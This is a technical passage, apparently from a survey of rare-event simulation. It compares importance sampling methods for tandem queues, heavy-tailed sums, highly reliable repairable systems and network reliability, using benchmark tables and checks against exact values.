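The tandem queue has the same structure. It is most likely to overflow through a buildup at the slower server. If the second server is slower, the first queue can also fill while the second is nearly empty, with a probability that decays as (λ/μ₁)ⁿ. The swapped rates rarely produce such paths and give them very large weights when they do. Bai and colleagues' argument that a missed minor region does little harm therefore applies when μ₁ is clearly larger than μ₂. When μ₁ and μ₂ are equal, the probabilities of both kinds of overflow decay at the same rate, as do those of all the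 combinations in which each queue fills partly.

### Rates that depend on the state

The obvious fix is to use different rates when the second queue is empty. Dupuis and colleagues found a systematic way to choose these rates and proved that the resulting method is asymptotically efficient.

They treat the choice as a game. One player picks the event probabilities for the simulation in each state, so as to keep the second moment small. An imaginary opponent picks the path the queue takes, so as to make it large. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two queue lengths divided by n, and let W(x) be the exponential rate at which the second moment decays for runs that start from x. For large n, W satisfies an Isaacs equation, the standard equation for games of this type:

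λ exp(−w₁/2) + μ₁ exp((w₁ − w₂)/2) + μ₂ exp(w₂/2) = 1

Here w₁ and w₂ are the slopes of W in the two directions. The original paper has the equation in an equivalent logarithmic form. W must also be zero where the total reaches n, and its slope must satisfy a condition wherever a queue is empty.

A subsolution, a smooth function that satisfies these conditions as inequalities, is enough to guarantee that the second moment decays at a rate of at least W(0). Since p decays at the rate γ = log(μ₂/λ), the aim is to find a subsolution with W(0) as close as possible to 2γ.

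Parekh and Walrand's swap corresponds to W = 2γ(1 − x₁ − x₂). This satisfies the equation and has W(0) = 2γ, but it decreases as customers enter an empty second queue, which W must not do. De Boer and Scheinhardt (2007), in *Alternative proof and interpretations for a recent state-dependent importance sampling scheme*, explain the inequalities without game theory. The inequalities amount to requiring a likelihood ratio of at most 1 for any sequence of events that returns the system to the same state. A fictitious service at the empty second queue leaves the state unchanged, but its likelihood ratio under the swap is μ₂/λ, which is greater than 1.

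Dupuis and colleagues combine three simple functions, using two small constants ε and δ. Before each event, the algorithm does the following.

1. It computes W₁ = 2γ(1 − x₁ − x₂) − δ, W₂ = 2γ(1 − x₁) − 2δ and W₃ = 2γ − 3δ.
2. It gives each function a share proportional to exp(−W/ε), so the smallest of the three dominates.
3. It mixes the corresponding event probabilities in these shares and draws the next event from the mixture.
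4. It multiplies the weight by the event's original probability divided by its probability in the mixture.

For the running example, the event probabilities are as follows.

| Function | Where it dominates | Arrival | First server | Second server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | second queue occupied | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| W₂ | second queue empty, first occupied | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| W₃ | system nearly empty | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

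When the second queue is empty, the algorithm slows the first server instead of the second, which is also how the first queue fills in a real overflow. The change is abrupt. With n = 20, ε = 0.02 and ten customers in the first queue, the share of W₂ falls from 98% when the second queue is empty to 3% when it holds one customer.

The proof requires ε and δ to shrink as n grows, with ε shrinking faster than δ but more slowly than 1/n. Dupuis and colleagues recommend δ = −ε log ε. They also found that for a fixed n, results get worse if ε is too small.

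### How the repaired method performs

Dupuis and colleagues tested the method on the example with equal service rates, where the ordinary swap gives an estimator with infinite variance. Each estimate below comes from 20,000 runs with ε = 0.02.

| n | Exact p | Estimate | Reported relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹² | 5.8 × 10⁻¹² | 5% |
| 30 | 2.63 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.73 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7% |
| 40 | 1.03 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.05 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3% |
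| 50 | 3.80 × 10⁻³¹ | 3.75 × 10⁻³¹ | 4% |

All four estimates are within one standard error of the exact value, and the error does not clearly grow as p falls by 19 orders of magnitude.

The method extends to longer chains of queues. For four queues, Dupuis and colleagues could compute the exact probabilities, and their estimates agree with these. They judged the state space for nine queues too large for exact computation, so they took their reference values from ten million runs of the same algorithm. Agreement with those values therefore shows only that estimates from fewer runs match estimates from many.

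The formula for the average number of climbs provides the missing check on the published reference values for nine queues. With λ = 0.01 and service rates of 0.11, ρ is 1/11, and the formula with the factor 1 − ρ gives 3.30 × 10⁻¹⁴ for n = 20 and 2.21 × 10⁻²³ for n = 30. The published values are 3.18 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 2.16 × 10⁻²³, which are 4% and 2% lower. The formula also exceeds the exact values for four queues by 2% to 3%, so the published values for nine queues are probably accurate. An exact solution for n = 20 would require solving 6.9 million equations with about ten terms each, which is feasible on a present-day computer.

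Other repairs also change the rates when the second queue is empty or nearly empty. In 2007 Nicola and Zaburnenko used a linear transition between two sets of rates and tuned its width by experiment for each case. De Boer and Scheinhardt, in *A new, analysis-based, change of measure for tandem queues*, derived the transition from an approximate formula for p. Their simulations suggested bounded relative error for most rates, and numerical calculations confirmed this. Another calculation showed that the variance is infinite in a very narrow range of nearly equal service rates. Simulations at a few parameter values could easily have missed that range.

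Buijsrogge and colleagues showed in 2021 that the subsolution of Dupuis and colleagues belongs to a family of subsolutions that lead to efficient estimators. They also pointed to an algorithm by Blanchet that achieves bounded relative error. The algorithm relies on the time-reversed queue, whose behaviour is known for exponential times but not for most other distributions.

### Queues with other time distributions

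Real interarrival and service times are seldom exponential. When they are not, the next event depends on how long each current service has lasted as well as on the queue lengths. Buijsrogge, de Boer and Scheinhardt (2019), in *Importance sampling for non-Markovian tandem queues using subsolutions*, therefore add the remaining time until the next arrival and the remaining service times to the state. They change each distribution by exponential tilting, which multiplies its density by exp(θt) for a constant θ and rescales the result. Their proof of asymptotic efficiency assumes that all interarrival and service times are bounded and depends on a conjecture about the lengths of the simulated paths.

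In one of their tests, customers arrive exactly every 1.1 time units, and both service times are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Each result in the table comes from a million runs.

| Overflow level | Estimate | Reported relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.34 × 10⁻³ | 8.8% |
| 60 | 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.4% |
| 100 | 8.78 × 10⁻²⁶ | 2.9% |
| 220 | 3.20 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.4% |
| 500 | 4.30 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ | 1.4% |

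At level 20, plain Monte Carlo with a million runs would have had a relative error of only about 2.7%. The comparison is even worse for importance sampling when the first service time is uniform between 0 and 2 and the second between 0.5 and 1.5. The reported error at level 20 is then 48%, compared with about 4% for plain Monte Carlo at the estimated probability. An asymptotic guarantee evidently gives little assurance of accuracy when the event is only moderately rare.

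The tables for these tests also lack exact values, which were the main advantage of the original benchmark. The remaining times are continuous, so there is no finite set of linear equations to solve. The reported errors are computed from the simulated weights, and errors computed this way can be misleading for the ordinary swap. Plain Monte Carlo could have checked the results at level 20, but not at the levels where the method is most useful.

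Buijsrogge and colleagues obtained good results with exponential arrival times, which their proof does not cover, but not with exponential service times. They attribute this to service times having no upper limit. The approach also requires service times whose tails fall at least exponentially fast. For heavier tails, exp(θt) grows faster than the density decays for every positive θ, so the tilted distribution does not exist.

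## Sums of heavy-tailed variables

Exponential tilting fails for the heavier service-time distributions in the previous section. A sum of n independent positive variables with a common distribution shows the problem in its simplest form. The failure probability is

p = P(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ > u)

In insurance, the terms are claims and u is the company's reserve. In a single-server queue with random arrivals, a customer's waiting time has the same distribution as a sum with a random number of terms. Most benchmarks use one of three distributions, given here by the tail probability F̄(x) = P(X > x):

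- Pareto: F̄(x) = 1/(1 + x)ᵅ
- Weibull with shape β below 1: F̄(x) = exp(−xᵝ)
- Lognormal: F̄(x) = Φ(−(ln x)/σ), where ln X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

### Tilting and why it needs light tails

Tilting by a constant θ changes the density of each term from f(x) to exp(θx)f(x)/M(θ), where M(θ) is the moment generating function, the average of exp(θX). A sample with sum S then has weight M(θ)ⁿ exp(−θS). Every failing sample has a sum above u, so its weight is at most M(θ)ⁿ exp(−θu). The usual choice of θ gives the tilted sum a mean of u.

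For ten exponential variables with mean 1 and a threshold of u = 30, the exact failure probability is 7.1 × 10⁻⁶. Tilting raises each variable's mean to 3 and gives a relative error of 10% with about 790 samples, while plain Monte Carlo needs 14 million for the same error. *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* (2017) proves that a similar method is asymptotically efficient for Weibull-like terms with shape above 1.

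For the three heavy-tailed distributions, M(θ) is infinite for every positive θ. It is finite for negative θ, and *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014) uses negative values to estimate the probability that a lognormal sum is unusually small, but they don't help with large sums.

### One large term

Heavy-tailed sums also differ in that they usually become large through one large term rather than several moderately large ones. Two exponential terms both exceed u/2 with probability exp(−u/2)² = exp(−u), which is also the probability that a single term exceeds u. With Pareto terms, for α = 2 and u = 100, one given term exceeds 100 with probability 9.8 × 10⁻⁵, while two given terms both exceed 50 with probability only 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

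All three distributions above are subexponential, meaning that P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > u)/F̄(u) approaches n as u grows. Since nF̄(u) is also approximately the probability that the largest term exceeds u, Asmussen, Binswanger and Højgaard (2000), in *Rare events simulation for heavy-tailed distributions*, conclude that the sum can become large only because one of its terms does. This suggests the one-term approximation p ≈ nF̄(u).

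The approximation can be checked exactly for two Pareto terms with α = 2. Integrating over the first term gives

p = 2/[(u + 1)(u + 2)] + 6u/[(u + 1)(u + 2)³] + 12 ln(u + 1)/(u + 2)⁴

| u | Exact p | One-term approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.97 × 10⁻² | 1.65 × 10⁻² | 16% too low |
| 100 | 2.002 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.961 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1% too low |
| 1,000 | 2.000 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.996 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% too low |

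The approximation is too low because the other term contributes about 1 on average, so the large term does not have to reach u by itself.

### Reference values for more terms

Sums of more than two terms usually require numerical convolution. A program rounds each term to a grid and builds up the distribution of the sum from the distributions of its parts:

P(A + B > u) = P(A > u) + Σ P(A = i) P(B > u − i), with i running over the grid points up to u

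Rounding every term down gives a lower bound on p, and rounding every term up gives an upper bound. Since the calculation only adds and multiplies positive numbers, very small probabilities keep their relative accuracy.

Fourier inversion is faster, because the transform of the sum is the nth power of the transform of one term. But double-precision arithmetic leaves absolute errors of around 10⁻¹⁶, so the method can't accurately compute probabilities smaller than that. *High-Resolution Tensor-Network Fourier Methods for Exponentially Compressed Non-Gaussian Aggregate Distributions* (2026) computes the distribution of a sum of 100 lognormal terms with a compressed Fourier method and a tail tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. It reports that the common Fenton–Wilkinson approximation, which replaces the sum with one lognormal variable of the same mean and variance, severely underestimates the far right tail.

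If the number of terms N is random, p is the sum over n of P(N = n) times the probability for n terms. For waiting times, N is geometric, with P(N = n) = (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, where ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. A recursion then replaces the series. If fᵢ is the probability that a term, rounded up, equals i grid steps, the probability qⱼ that the whole sum equals j steps is

qⱼ = ρ(f₁qⱼ₋₁ + f₂qⱼ₋₂ + … + fⱼq₀), with q₀ = 1 − ρ

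Exponential terms with mean 1 provide a check on the program, since the exact answer is then ρ exp(−(1 − ρ)u).

Comparing estimates with an exact value can reveal bias that their standard deviations don't show. *Efficient calculation of risk measures by importance sampling* (2009) tests methods for estimating the mean of a sum of Pareto variables, given that the sum exceeds a threshold. For ten terms with α = 3 and a threshold that the sum exceeds with probability 1%, the true mean is 19.26. Over 100 repetitions, one importance sampling method averaged 20.04, which is 4% too high, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Another averaged 19.26, with a larger standard deviation of 0.40.

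### Early conditional estimators

An obvious sampler based on the single-large-term principle forces one term above u and draws the others as usual. Asmussen and colleagues point out that it can never produce a sum above u in which no term exceeds u. In the two-term example with u = 100, it would miss 2% of p however many samples it drew.

Knowing the approximate distribution of the large term beyond u does not necessarily give an efficient sampler either. For a single Weibull variable with shape below 1, the excess over u is approximately exponential for large u. But a sampler that draws the excess from that exponential distribution has infinite variance at every u, because the true excess has a heavier tail and the importance weights grow without limit as the excess increases.

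Conditional Monte Carlo avoids both difficulties. Its simplest version draws all terms but the last, adds them to get S′, and records F̄(u − S′), the probability that the last term takes the sum past u. But when one of the drawn terms exceeds u, the recorded value is 1. This happens with probability about (n − 1)F̄(u), so the variance remains of the same order as for plain Monte Carlo.

Asmussen and Binswanger proposed a better version in 1997 that draws all n terms, discards the largest, and computes the probability of failure given the rest. Asmussen and colleagues proved in 2000 that this method is asymptotically efficient for Pareto-like tails with α above 1. They also proposed drawing every term from a distribution with a much heavier tail, a method that is asymptotically efficient for Weibull and lognormal terms too.

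### The Asmussen–Kroese estimator

In *Improved Algorithms for Rare Event Simulation with Heavy Tails* (2006), Asmussen and Kroese found a simpler and much more accurate estimator, which follows from two observations.

1. Exactly one term is the largest, and by symmetry each of the n terms is equally likely to be. Therefore p is n times the probability that the sum exceeds u and the last term is the largest.
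2. Suppose the first n − 1 terms have sum S′ and maximum M′. The last term must then exceed M′ to be the largest and u − S′ to take the sum past u. The probability of this is F̄(max(M′, u − S′)).

The algorithm therefore draws n − 1 terms, computes

Z = n F̄(max(M′, u − S′))

and averages Z over many draws. In the two-term example with u = 100, a first term of 1 gives Z = 2/100² = 2.00 × 10⁻⁴, and a first term of 3 gives 2.08 × 10⁻⁴. The exact answer is 2.002 × 10⁻⁴, so even a single draw is usually close. The next table compares the methods on this example.

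| Method | Draws for a relative error of 1% |
|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 50 million |
| Conditioning on the first term | 25 million |
| Discarding the larger term | 110,000 |
| Asmussen–Kroese | 44 |

The relative error of one Asmussen–Kroese draw falls from 28% at u = 10 to 6.6% at u = 100 and 0.8% at u = 1,000.

The relative error stays bounded for Pareto terms because Z never exceeds nF̄(u/n). If M′ is below u/n, then S′ is below (n − 1)u/n, so u − S′ is above u/n. The larger of M′ and u − S′ is therefore always at least u/n, which gives the limit on Z. For large u this limit is about nᵅp, so the second moment of Z is at most about nᵅp². Asmussen and Kroese prove bounded relative error for all regularly varying tails, which behave like a power of x apart from a slowly changing factor. They extend the result to random numbers of terms under a condition on the moments of N. They believed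 theirs was the first estimator with this property for heavy tails.

For Weibull terms, the result depends on the shape β. The main risk to efficiency is a draw in which one of the first n − 1 terms is near u/2. The probability of such a draw is about exp(−(u/2)ᵝ), and Z is then of the same size, so the draw contributes about exp(−3(u/2)ᵝ) to the second moment. Asymptotic efficiency requires this contribution to be no larger than exp(−2uᵝ), so 3/2ᵝ ≥ 2, which gives β ≤ 0.585. According to *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013), the relative error falls to zero if β is below about 0.369.

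Asmussen and Kroese tested the method on geometric sums with 10⁷ draws per case. For Pareto terms with α = 0.5, the 95% interval extended only 0.03% to 0.05% either side of the estimate, even for a probability of 10⁻¹¹. Nearly all of this error came from the random number of terms, and a standard correction reduced it to below 0.0005% in the rarest cases. Ghamami and Ross later showed how to improve the method for both fixed and random numbers of terms in *Improving the Asmussen–Kroese-Type Simulation Estimators* (2012).

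### Weibull terms near the light-tailed border

The same tests show how inaccurate the one-term approximation can be. For geometric sums, the approximation is ρF̄(u)/(1 − ρ), and Asmussen and Kroese chose u to make this value a round number. The table gives their estimates for ρ = 0.75.

| One-term approximation | Estimate for β = 0.5 | Estimate for β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 3.14 × 10⁻² | 9.68 × 10⁻² |
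| 10⁻⁵ | 2.51 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.75 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1.33 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.58 × 10⁻⁷ |

The paper almost certainly has the headings of these two columns swapped. In the last row, u = 698 for β = 0.5, and adjusting the one-term value for the typical size of the other terms raises it to about 1.32 × 10⁻¹¹. This is close to the 1.33 × 10⁻¹¹ printed for β = 0.75. That printed value is too low for β = 0.75, where u = 79, because a sum of exponential terms with the same mean would exceed 79 with probability 5.0 × 10⁻⁸, and the Weibull terms have a heavier tail.

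With the columns exchanged, the approximation is 25% too low in the last row for β = 0.5. For β = 0.75, the true value is nearly 26,000 times larger than the approximation, and this error grows with u over the range in the table. In this case, the sum exceeds u mainly because it has many terms of moderate size. The estimator is also less precise for β = 0.75. Its 95% interval in the last row extends 44% either side of the estimate, compared with 0.12% for β = 0.5.

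### Long random walks

The number of terms can also be large or random. A common benchmark is the probability that a random walk with downward drift exceeds u before falling below zero. Bassamboo, Juneja and Zeevi (2007) prove in *On the Efficiency Loss of State-independent Importance Sampling* that, when the steps have Pareto-like tails, no sampler that draws every step independently from the same changed distribution is asymptotically efficient for this problem.

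To produce the large jump often enough, the sampler must take probability away from ordinary steps. Each ordinary step then raises the weight slightly, and these factors multiply along paths with many ordinary steps before the jump. If the lower tail is no heavier than the upper one, the ratio log E[Z²]/log p cannot exceed 2 − 1/(1 + α) in the limit. For α = 2 this bound is 5/3, so the relative variance grows at least roughly as p^(−1/3). At p = 10⁻⁶ that suggests a factor of about 100, still far below the million for plain Monte Carlo.

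Sampling that depends on the current position avoids this limit. Blanchet and Glynn developed such a scheme in 2008. They approximated the ideal sampler, which weights each step by the probability of reaching the rare event from the resulting position. They controlled the variance with Lyapunov inequalities, which are checked one step at a time and bound the second moment from every starting position. *Efficient Simulation and Conditional Functional Limit Theorems for Ruinous Heavy-tailed Random Walks* (2010) credits this approach with the first provably efficient estimator for a general class of heavy-tailed steps, including Weibull ones. A simpler family of schemes draws each step from a mixture of two distributions, one for ordinary moves and one for large jumps. These schemes can achieve bounded relative error for regularly varying tails but, according to the same paper, are unsuitable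 for other heavy tails.

Bassamboo and colleagues also tested a position-dependent sampler on a queue whose exact overflow probabilities they could compute from linear equations. They did 500,000 runs for each of 18 combinations of tail, load and threshold. The exact value fell outside the 95% confidence interval for three combinations, compared with about one expected by chance. All three had the lower threshold of 100 customers and relatively light tails (α = 9 or 19), where a sampler based on a single large jump is least accurate.

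Murthy, Juneja and Blanchet (2012), in *State-Independent Importance Sampling for Random Walks with Regularly Varying Increments*, showed that sampling the steps independently can still work if the event is first divided into parts. For a sum of n terms, the dominant part contains the outcomes in which at least one term reaches u. The method chooses a term at random, draws it conditional on exceeding u, and draws the others as usual. The weight is nF̄(u) divided by the number of terms above u, as in Au and Beck's estimator for linear oscillators. A different sampler handles the remaining outcomes, and the relative error of the combined estimate tends to zero. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which applies to a single sampling distribution for the whole event.

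When the steps of a random walk have infinite variance, the average time to reach a high level, given that the walk reaches it, is infinite. Even a zero-variance sampler would therefore take infinitely long on average. Murthy and colleagues prove that their framework cannot give an estimator both finite variance and a finite average running time when α is below 1.5.

### Lognormal sums

The lognormal distribution is subexponential for every σ, but with a small σ it looks almost normal over the range that matters in practice. In *Accurate Computation of the Distribution of Sums of Dependent Log-Normals*, Botev, Salomone and Mackinlay (2017) tested the Asmussen–Kroese estimator on the sum of 30 independent lognormal variables with σ = 0.25, which has a mean of about 31. They used 10⁷ draws for each estimate and took the reference values from their own method.

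| u | Reference value | Asmussen–Kroese estimate | Its reported relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7% |
| 42 | 2.29 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 55% |
| 48 | 1.93 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.13 × 10⁻²⁵ | 32% |
| 54 | 8.58 × 10⁻³³ | 3.96 × 10⁻³³ | 15% |
| 60 | 4.26 × 10⁻³⁹ | 3.86 × 10⁻³⁹ | 5% |
| 90 | 1.48 × 10⁻⁵⁸ | 1.48 × 10⁻⁵⁸ | 0.2% |

At u = 48, the estimate is about 9,000 times too low. When the sum reaches 48, it is usually because all 30 terms are around 1.6 instead of 1. The estimator draws 29 terms, which typically sum to about 30, and computes the probability that the last one exceeds the remaining 18. A typical draw therefore gives about 10⁻²⁹. The draws needed for a correct average are too rare to appear in the simulation.

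A saddlepoint approximation, which is a rough calculation that treats all 30 terms as moderately large, supports the reference values. At u = 48 it gives about 2.0 × 10⁻²¹.

The usual safeguards would not have revealed this failure, because the estimator is accurate both at u = 36, where plain Monte Carlo can check it, and at very large u, where the asymptotic theory applies. The one-term approximation needs a larger u than the estimator does to become useful. At u = 90 it is still about 5 × 10¹² times too low, because the other 29 terms contribute 30 of the required 90.

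Positive correlation makes the approximation even worse. In one of Botev and colleagues' examples, it becomes useful only for probabilities below about 10⁻²³³. The same problem undermines methods that split the event into a dominant and a residual part, because the residual part contributes nearly all of the probability at practical values of u. Botev and colleagues criticise one such method because its reported error can be far too small, even though its relative error provably tends to zero. They recommend estimators whose variance can be estimated reliably, and prove that their own has this property.

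General-purpose methods can treat lognormal sums as functions of normal variables, so the inputs are no longer heavy-tailed. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) include a sum of ten correlated lognormals among their test problems and compare their sampler with cross-entropy methods, subset simulation and others. They draw from a mixture of normal distributions and require each component's covariance matrix to exceed half the original one, which guarantees that the estimator has finite variance for any failure set. They stress that this variance may still be too large for a practical number of samples. Botev and colleagues tested an example, a sampler that only increases the variance of all 30 normal variables. It meets the covariance condition, but at u = 45 its estimated relative error was at least 23% for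 every setting they tried, even with 10⁷ draws.

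## Systems of very reliable components and networks that may disconnect

A computer or power system with spare parts usually fails when several components fail separately before repairs catch up, unlike a heavy-tailed sum, which usually becomes large through a single term. Researchers test simulation methods for such systems on repairable systems that change over time and on static networks whose links either work or do not.

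### Failure before full repair

A highly reliable Markovian system has several types of components. Each working component fails at a small rate, such as ε, 2ε or ε², and each failed one returns to service at rate 1. As in the tandem queue, all times are exponentially distributed, so the state is the number of failed components of each type. The system starts with every component working, so the first event must be a component failure. The failure probability p is the chance that the whole system then fails before every component works again. The mean time to system failure is the average time from the start until either of these outcomes, divided by p.

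Take a system with one component of type A, which fails at rate ε², and three of type B, which fail at rate ε. The system fails if A fails or if all three Bs are down together. Let h₁ and h₂ be the probabilities of system failure when one or two Bs are down. Looking one event ahead gives

p = (ε² + 3εh₁)/(3ε + ε²)

h₁ = (ε² + 2εh₂)/(1 + 2ε + ε²)

h₂ = (ε + ε² + 2h₁)/(2 + ε + ε²)

For ε = 10⁻⁵, the solution is p = 3.33 × 10⁻⁶. Nearly all of it comes from cycles in which A fails first, which have a probability of about ε/3. The path through three B failures contributes about ε², or 10⁻¹⁰.

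### Simple and balanced failure biasing

In a plain simulation, repairs nearly always come before further failures. Failure biasing is a form of importance sampling that raises the total probability of a failure to a constant ρ whenever a repair is also possible. Tuffin (2015), in *Rare event simulation applied to dependability analysis*, puts ρ between 0.5 and 0.9. Simple failure biasing keeps the relative probabilities of the failure types unchanged, while balanced failure biasing makes all types equally likely. The table shows the probabilities for ε = 10⁻⁵ and ρ = 0.5.

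| State and next event | Original | Simple | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working: A fails | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 |
| One B down: another B fails | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One B down: A fails | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 |
| One B down: repair | 0.99998 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With simple biasing, A never fails in nine out of ten simulations of 10,000 runs each. The estimate is then about 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 33,000 times too low. The simulation still seems to work well, because about a third of the runs end in system failure and the reported relative error is 1.7%.

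Simple biasing would need 30 million runs to reach a true relative error of 10%, as many as plain Monte Carlo. This is because the first event is the one that matters, and simple biasing leaves its probabilities unchanged. Balanced biasing needs about 100 runs, however small ε is.

### When the relative error stays bounded

Failure biasing was largely a heuristic until Shahabuddin (1994) analyzed it mathematically in *Importance Sampling for the Simulation of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems*. He proved that the relative error of balanced failure biasing stays bounded as the component failure rates go to zero.

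The main reason is a comparison of exponents. Suppose p shrinks like εʳ. Take one path to system failure whose original probability shrinks like εᵐ and whose probability under the sampler shrinks like εˡ. Its contribution to the second moment is the square of the first divided by the second, which shrinks like ε²ᵐ⁻ˡ. For the relative error to stay bounded, this must shrink at least as fast as p², so

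l ≤ 2(m − r)

Balanced biasing gives every step towards failure a probability that does not depend on ε, so l is zero for every path, and the condition always holds because m is at least r. In the example, the path on which A fails first has m = r = 1, so l would have to be zero for the condition to hold, but simple biasing gives l = 1.

Nakayama (1996), in *General conditions for bounded relative error in simulations of highly reliable Markovian systems*, proved a necessary condition for bounded relative error under any importance sampling scheme for these systems. He also found a necessary and sufficient condition for a class of schemes that included every failure biasing method then in the literature. The inequality above is a special case of one in L'Ecuyer and Tuffin's *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting* (2008).

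According to *A Characterization of the Simple Failure-Biasing Method*, simple biasing has bounded relative error when the system is balanced, meaning that all failure rates are of the same order in ε. On unbalanced systems it may lose this property. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin add that for simple biasing, bounded relative error and asymptotic efficiency are equivalent. The second moment and p² are both powers of ε here, so their ratio either stays bounded or grows like a power of 1/ε, and the slow growth seen with a shifted normal distribution cannot occur.

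Confidence intervals also require that the normal approximation behind them does not get worse as the system becomes more reliable. *Bounded normal approximation in simulations of highly reliable Markovian systems* (1999) establishes when this holds.

### A bound that is too large to help

L'Ecuyer and Tuffin tested balanced biasing on a system with n components of each of three types. The types' failure rates are ε, 1.5ε and 2ε², and the system fails when any type has fewer than two working components. Each estimate comes from about a million runs.

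| n | ε | Best estimate | Balanced biasing | Approximate zero-variance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 0.001 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 12 | 0.1 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 12 | 0.001 | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸ |

In the last row, balanced biasing is wrong by 12 orders of magnitude, although Shahabuddin's theorem applies. The system usually fails after eleven consecutive failures of the second type. With ρ = 0.5, balanced biasing chooses that type with probability 1/3 at the first step and 1/6 at each of the next ten, so it follows this path about once in 180 million runs. The relative variance of a single run is therefore about 1.8 × 10⁸. This variance is bounded because it does not grow as ε shrinks, but reaching a relative error of 10% would take 18 billion runs.

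The best estimates come from long runs of L'Ecuyer and Tuffin's importance sampling methods, so they are not independent of the methods in the last column. Readers can check them by hand when ε is small. For n = 12, the first failure is of the second type with probability 0.6. When k components of that type are down, the next event is another such failure with probability about (12 − k) × 1.5ε/k. Multiplying these factors gives 0.6 × 11 × (1.5ε)¹⁰, or 3.8 × 10⁻²⁸ for ε = 0.001, which agrees with the table. This approximation is too rough for ε = 0.1, but the system has only 1,331 working states, so a computer could solve the linear equations almost instantly and replace all four estimates with exact values.

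The method in the last column, like Blanchet and Glynn's scheme for random walks, approximates the ideal sampler, which requires the unknown failure probability from every state. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin replace that probability with the probability of the most likely path to failure, or with a sum over a few such paths, which a shortest-path algorithm finds easily. In the system with one A and three Bs, this sampler would begin with a failure of A in all but about 3 of 100,000 runs. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin prove that the method has bounded relative error. The relative error goes to zero if the approximation includes all the dominant paths.

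They also used a computer system from Shahabuddin's paper, with two pairs of processors, two pairs of disk controllers and six clusters of four disks. It fails if both units of any pair are down or if any cluster has two disks down. Balanced biasing would need about 2,000 runs for a relative error of 10%, while a single run of the new method has a relative error of 3%. The stated failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ does not quite match the stated rates. The ten ways in which two components of the same group can fail in succession have a total probability of 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, and longer paths add only about 0.1% to that.

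### Networks whose links fail independently

The second kind of problem involves a network of nodes and links without repairs. Each link fails independently with probability q. The failure probability u, called the unreliability, is the chance that no path of working links joins two chosen nodes.

Two rules simplify many networks. Two links in series act as one link that fails with probability 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂), and two parallel links act as one that fails with probability q₁q₂. When neither rule applies, one can pick a link and treat the cases in which it works and fails separately. The smallest example is the bridge, which has two routes of two links each and a fifth link between their midpoints. If the fifth link works, the network becomes two parallel pairs in series, and if it fails, two series pairs in parallel. Weighting the two cases gives

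u = (1 − q)[1 − (1 − q²)²] + q[1 − (1 − q)²]² = 2q² + 2q³ − 5q⁴ + 2q⁵

For q = 0.01 this is 2.02 × 10⁻⁴.

In a general network, the number of cases can double with every link. Botev, L'Ecuyer and colleagues (2015) note in *Static network reliability estimation under the Marshall-Olkin copula* that computing u exactly is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. For example, when q = ½, all 2ᵐ combinations of working and failed links in a network of m links are equally likely, so u is the number of disconnecting combinations divided by 2ᵐ. No known algorithm computes u exactly and quickly for every network.

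Published exact values can be wrong even for small networks. *Exact solutions for the two- and all-terminal reliabilities of a simple ladder network* corrects one published probability of connection from 0.9304662 to 0.9379226. The older value overstates the failure probability by 12%.

### The dodecahedron

The most common test network is shaped like a dodecahedron, with 20 nodes, 30 links and three links at each node. The two chosen nodes are usually at opposite corners. *Splitting in Source–Terminal Network Reliability Estimation* includes it among eight benchmark networks, one of which is the 1972 Arpanet. The series and parallel rules do not simplify it, but a program that checks ten million combinations of working and failed links per second would get through all 2³⁰ in under two minutes.

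For small q, counting the smallest cuts is enough. A cut is a set of links whose failure separates the two nodes. The only cuts of three links are those that isolate one of the chosen nodes, so u is about 2q³. Six cuts of four links separate a chosen node and one neighbour from the rest. Continuing to five links and correcting for overlaps gives

u ≈ 2q³ + 6q⁴ + 18q⁵

The next table compares this formula with estimates from Tuffin's *Some applications of importance sampling to dependability analysis* (2016). His confidence intervals imply 10,000 runs per estimate.

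| q | Formula | Estimate | Relative error of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 2.78 × 10⁻³ | 2.896 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 |
| 10⁻² | 2.0618 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0678 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 |
| 10⁻³ | 2.0060 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0076 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.057 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.0006 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0007 × 10⁻¹² | 0.017 |

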